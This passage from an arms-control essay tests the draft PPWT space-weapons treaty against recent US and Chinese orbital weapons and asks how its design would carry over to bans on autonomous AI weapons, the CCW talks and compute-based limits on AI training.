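Suppose that the American weapons are jammers. An orbital jammer is built to disrupt other objects, so the draft would probably have banned putting it in orbit. A defensive purpose would not have exempted it, because the definition of a weapon has no exception for defence. The self-defence clause preserves a right to respond to an armed attack, which is hard to stretch into a right to station weapons in peacetime. The United States might have argued that the satellite was a communications relay with an unusually strong transmitter if its Air Force secretary had not already called it a weapon. Switching the jammer on would probably not have been a further violation unless it left damage.

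The Chinese case is clearer, if the unnamed sources are right. Shiyan-33 carried a projectile meant to destroy missiles. The projectile would count as a weapon under the draft's definition even though its reported target was not a satellite. China launched Shiyan-33 on 27 March 2026 and would have broken the ban about an hour and a half later, when the satellite completed its first orbit. Firing the projectile in October, whether or not it hit, would probably not have been a separate violation, because China did not aim it at another state's satellite.

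China would have complied fully with the draft treaty if it had kept the satellite in a warehouse at the launch site, and the same is true of the American weapons. Rocca complained about this breakout problem in 2008.

An earlier Chinese test is harder to classify. In 2021, according to Reuters, China sent a hypersonic weapon through low orbit and then down towards a target. Beijing said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. Such a flight closely fits the draft's phrase about following part of an orbit before leaving it, but a lawyer could still ask whether a glider that performs its task in the atmosphere was "designed to operate" in space.

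For seven months, nobody outside the two governments could have proved that Shiyan-33 was a weapon. Chinese state media described its mission as experiments on the space environment. The American company Vantor photographed it in August from about 50 kilometres away, and the pictures show steerable thrusters, solar panels and an antenna. Trevithick found no clear sign in them of a launcher for an interceptor, though he adds that an interceptor in a vacuum need not look like a missile. The test was easier to detect. American sensors evidently picked it up despite an attempt to mask it and the lack of dangerous debris. But the public learned of it only a month later, from anonymous sources. Under a treaty, Washington would have had to decide how much intelligence to reveal to convince everyone else.

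### What the sequence proves

The PPWT was meant to keep weapons out of orbit before any had been deployed there. That period is over, and a treaty drafted now would have to deal with satellites already in orbit. Its parties would need to agree on which satellites were weapons and how to confirm that a state had removed them or switched them off.

One test, however, is still far from a working defence. Samson told Reuters that covering the whole Earth would take "thousands and thousands of interceptors". The American programme, Golden Dome, was aiming for a first test in 2028. States could therefore still agree to limit numbers before either side has a large fleet.

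China also did what its own draft would forbid, while still saying it opposed weapons in space. Some analysts see the October test as a response to Meink's announcement. The timing of the test may have been a response, but the weapon wasn't, because the satellite had launched almost six months before he spoke. Meink didn't say when the American weapons reached orbit, so it is unclear which country was first in this round.

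None of this shows that the treaty would have stopped either programme. It could not have entered into force without American ratification, and if the United States had been willing to ratify, it would presumably have dropped its plans for interceptors in orbit, which were one of China's reasons for building its own. But a party could still have launched a satellite like Shiyan-33 under the same scientific label and waited to see whether anybody noticed, or withdrawn with six months' notice. The treaty would have made an orbital test politically damaging. Whether that would have been enough depends on how badly the two governments wanted the weapons, and we can't tell that from the events of 2026.

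Nor does the test show that China and Russia were insincere from the start. In May 2024 China voted for a Russian text in the Security Council that called for keeping all weapons out of space. It failed, with seven votes for and seven against. By then the satellite that China launched two years later may well have been in development. But the draft treaty never forbade development, and a government can prefer a ban and still prepare for not getting one. After repeated American refusals, China had good reason to prepare. Meink made a similar argument for the United States, telling the forum that it had long held back on space weapons in the hope that others would too, until holding back became "irresponsible". China's conduct also fits the American suspicion that the draft was meant to restrain the United States while the sponsors caught up.

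## How far does the draft's design carry over to AI weapons?

Researchers looking for arms control lessons for AI mostly study nuclear, chemical and biological treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, lists the INF Treaty, START and the chemical and biological weapons conventions as models for limits on military AI. Space law comes up less often. Verity Harding, a researcher at DeepMind and Cambridge, has recommended the Outer Space Treaty as a guide for cooperation on AI, according to Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty*. In *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025) look at AI inside space systems, which they say space security diplomats have hardly discussed. Nobody appears to have compared the PPWT with a ban on AI weapons at length, so the comparison below is mostly new.

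### A ban on deployment, applied to three systems

An AI clause modelled on Article II of the PPWT, which bans placing weapons in space but not developing them, might read as follows. It is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

> States Parties shall not deploy autonomous weapon systems. An autonomous weapon system is any system produced or converted to select and attack targets, once activated, without further human action. A system is deployed once armed forces have it available for use in military operations.

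Suppose an army trains a model to recognize vehicles in a drone's video and steer the drone into them, tests it on its own ranges, and stores it on a server. The army has complied with the clause, just as a state that keeps an orbital interceptor in a warehouse would comply with the PPWT. But the army is closer to having a usable weapon, because it has tested the finished system, while the PPWT would not allow the state to test its interceptor in orbit. The army can also deploy faster. Each stored interceptor needs a rocket launch that others would detect, but an army that already flies thousands of drones under human control could install the model on many of them within days.

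Starting the ban at development would reduce that danger, but inspectors would then have to find a file that its owner can copy, encrypt and keep almost anywhere. The Hoover Institution points out that algorithms leave few physical traces, whereas inspectors could count chemical stockpiles and supervise their destruction.

The clause permits a drone already in service that finds targets by itself but waits for an operator to approve each strike. If a software update removes the approval step, the drone becomes a deployed autonomous weapon without any visible change. The PPWT has a similar problem with repair satellites. But an attack in orbit would expose the satellite's owner, whereas a drone strike looks the same from outside whether or not an operator approved it. Investigators might become suspicious if drones kept choosing new targets after jamming had cut their radio links. The owner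 could reply that somebody had approved the targets beforehand, and probably only the drone's records could show whether that was true.

It is also unclear when the violation began. If the manufacturer had built in an autonomous mode and left it switched off, someone could argue that the drone was "produced" from the start to attack without approval. The owner would answer that a mode that is switched off doesn't count.

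A general-purpose model adapted for military use may fall outside the clause. If a company trains a model to analyse images and text for business customers, and an army adapts it to pick out targets in surveillance footage, the company has not produced a weapon. The army has arguably converted the model into part of one, but only if the resulting system attacks by itself. If the system sends a list of targets to an officer for approval, the clause does not apply, no matter how little the officer checks it.

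Software of this kind can do great harm. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues describe the American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, in which Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Citing a Military Times investigation, they attribute the strike to the probable use of stale data by the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-driven intelligence platform, which still classified the school as a military compound. On their account, people deferred to the system but remained part of the process, so the clause would probably not have covered the strike. Systems like Maven are a lawful substitute for autonomous weapons under the clause, much as Earth-based ASATs are a lawful substitute for orbital ones under the PPWT.

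Better drafting could fix part of this. Natalie Nunn, in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), warns against definitions that depend on design. An existing protocol on incendiary weapons covers those "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and states have long argued about munitions that do burn people but may have another main purpose. Nunn would regulate what a system is allowed to do. A rule that a human must approve every target would make the argument about the locked mode unnecessary, and it would apply equally to an AI model adapted from business use. But the rule would not help anyone outside the army find out whether a human had approved a particular strike.

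### China's proposal to ban use

The closest diplomatic parallel comes from China, one of the PPWT's sponsors. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. On 13 April 2018 China told the CCW's expert group that it wanted to negotiate a protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons. Human Rights Watch (2018) said the same day that China had confirmed, when asked, that it meant a ban on use only. According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2018), China supported banning use, "but not development or production".

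This ban would apply at an even later stage than the PPWT's. A state could build autonomous weapons and issue them to front-line units without violating the ban until it used one. Kania (2018) reports in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that on the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

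China's definition is also narrow. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats five characteristics from its 2018 position paper:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

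China suggested a legal ban on weapons with all five characteristics. Other autonomous weapons would be "acceptable" if they stayed under human control, and each country would decide on its own measures for them. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* also treats the five characteristics as joint requirements. Kania noted that under the 2018 version, a weapon with a failsafe that could shut it down would fall outside the definition. The drone whose update removed human approval would therefore escape the ban if its operator could still recall it. Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody could stop and that attacked regardless of target, so China would give up very little.

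Chinese delegates dispute that the definition is narrow. In interviews quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, they said that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. That is a reasonable argument for including autonomy in the definition, but not for banning only weapons that are also unstoppable and indiscriminate.

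China's position has changed little since. The 2022 paper called for more "self-restraint" in research and development, but proposed no binding limit on either. Gerald Mako reports in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China kept the five criteria through the 2025 sessions and supported a binding instrument only "when the conditions are mature". China's *Working paper* (November 2025) called the CCW the most appropriate forum and asked for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns, but contained no new proposal for a ban.

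China has still been more accommodating than the United States or Russia, which both rejected negotiations on new law in 2018, as did Britain, France and Israel. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging work towards an agreement on autonomous weapons. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against. By then Russia was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons while still asking for binding rules on space weapons.

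### The talks of November 2026

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. The group's director said that only about a dozen opposed one. Halfway through the week, the group put the number of supporters at 98 in a post titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

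The CCW works by consensus, however, so the majority could not start negotiations alone. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the talks in detail, though Løvold clearly favours a treaty. A majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The United States and Russia weakened the wording during the week, and by about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text only proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a specific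 mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

The PPWT has been stuck for the same procedural reason, and states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid the problem by negotiating outside the CCW. Wan and colleagues recommend copying the talks that produced the ban on cluster munitions. A group of states started those talks in 2007, committed to a goal and a two-year deadline, and allowed voting so that no single government could block the text. In the end 111 states signed the treaty, but China, Russia and the United States stayed out, and Russian and Ukrainian forces have fired cluster munitions at each other since. Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty has nevertheless damaged the reputations of states that use the weapons.

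The PPWT requires all five permanent members of the Security Council to ratify it before it can enter into force. In an AI treaty, the same rule would give the United States and Russia another veto. Without that rule, the treaty might mainly bind countries that were not building the most advanced weapons. Those countries could still refuse to buy or host such weapons, but they could not stop the leading producers from making them.

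### Agreeing on the norm first

The PPWT's sponsors proposed agreeing on a ban first and adding verification later. The main argument for doing the same with autonomous weapons is that armies find a weapon much harder to give up once they have organized their training, purchasing and war plans around it. Verification may also take years to design, and a clear rule could influence what armies buy in the meantime.

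The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the best precedent. It bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but not their development or production, and it has no inspections. Armies kept their laser rangefinders and targeting aids. Nunn credits the protocol with stopping blinding lasers from becoming normal on the battlefield, and China has cited it as a model for its own proposal. The protocol shows that a ban can work even if it defines a weapon by purpose, permits its development and lacks verification.

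But states gave up little when they accepted the protocol on blinding lasers, because they saw no military need to blind people permanently. A campaign of blinding would also have been hard to conceal, since army doctors would have noticed the eye injuries. Armies do want autonomous weapons, which leave no such distinctive injury. Mako notes that AI-enabled drones with significant autonomous functions have already appeared in recent wars. Rebecca Crootof, whose work CNAS (2022) summarizes, found that countries tend to resist banning weapons of demonstrated military value. She also found that narrow, clear bans are more likely to be effective. This partly supports China's preference for a narrow definition, but not a definition so narrow that it excludes almost every weapon an army would want.

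An earlier ban on a future weapon did not last. In 1899 states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, when nobody could aim them accurately. By 1907 aircraft looked more promising, and states did not agree on a general renewal of the ban. An airman first dropped bombs from an aeroplane in war in 1911, and by the end of the First World War all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. Autonomous weapons look more like the aeroplane than the blinding laser, because their military value is growing.

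The record also gives little reason to expect that verification will follow. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The figures do not show how many of the unverified treaties states obeyed. But agreements with independent verification have become so rare that insisting on verification first could mean having no agreement.

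### Agreeing only on what can be checked

Governments that distrust one another can instead limit themselves to promises they can check, such as the moratorium on destructive anti-satellite tests. According to NDU Press (2024), the moratorium succeeded because of its narrow definition, which also leaves out jamming, lasers, cyberattacks and attacks from orbit.

The specialized chips that developers use to train large models are the easiest part of AI to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (2025), builds a draft agreement around these chips. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they fear such AI could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United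 States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility.

| | PPWT, 2014 draft | Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | MIRI draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ban covers | Placement in orbit | Use and transfer | Large training runs and some research |
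| How it identifies the banned item | Purpose | Purpose | Mainly the amount of computation |
| What remains lawful | Earth-based ASATs | Other military lasers | Existing AI and small training runs |
| Verification | Left to a possible later protocol | None | Chip tracking, inspectors, intelligence, interviews |

The chip limit would make secret training slow. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Large data centres would be harder to hide because they need a lot of electricity and thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. Inspectors also would not have to establish what a model was for, which avoids the PPWT's difficulty with spacecraft that have both peaceful and hostile uses.

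However, the draft would do little about the three systems discussed earlier. An image-recognition model small enough to run on a drone usually takes far less than 10²² operations to train, so an army could train one without telling anybody. An update that removes an approval step may require no training at all. The draft also preserves access to current AI applications, so an army might still adapt an existing general-purpose model for targeting. The draft could restrict the most capable future models, including any that armies wanted, but it would not ban autonomous weapons.

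It would not eliminate breakout either, because a country that expelled the inspectors would still have its chips. At the speed assumed above, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the upper threshold in less than three hours and could complete a run a thousand times that size in about four months. The other parties would know immediately that the inspectors had gone, which is more warning than they would get of a drone update. The draft provides for sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt the work.

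Better algorithms are another difficulty because they let developers train more capable models with the same computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which would be much harder than counting chips. The thresholds might also need frequent changes. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), provided for a conference at least once a year to discuss them, while the MIRI draft requires only a small number of governments to approve changes. The PPWT requires consensus for amendments, which would be a serious handicap here because one party could keep an outdated threshold in place.

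Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement. The United States and China would have to give up something both want and let inspectors into some of their most valuable facilities.

For autonomous weapons that armies already have, records may be more useful than chips. Nunn suggests that a treaty could require systems to log their actions and states to share information after an attack. A tamper-resistant log could show whether an operator had approved a drone's target, even if nobody could have checked the software beforehand. But the accused state would usually hold the log and would have to agree to hand it over.
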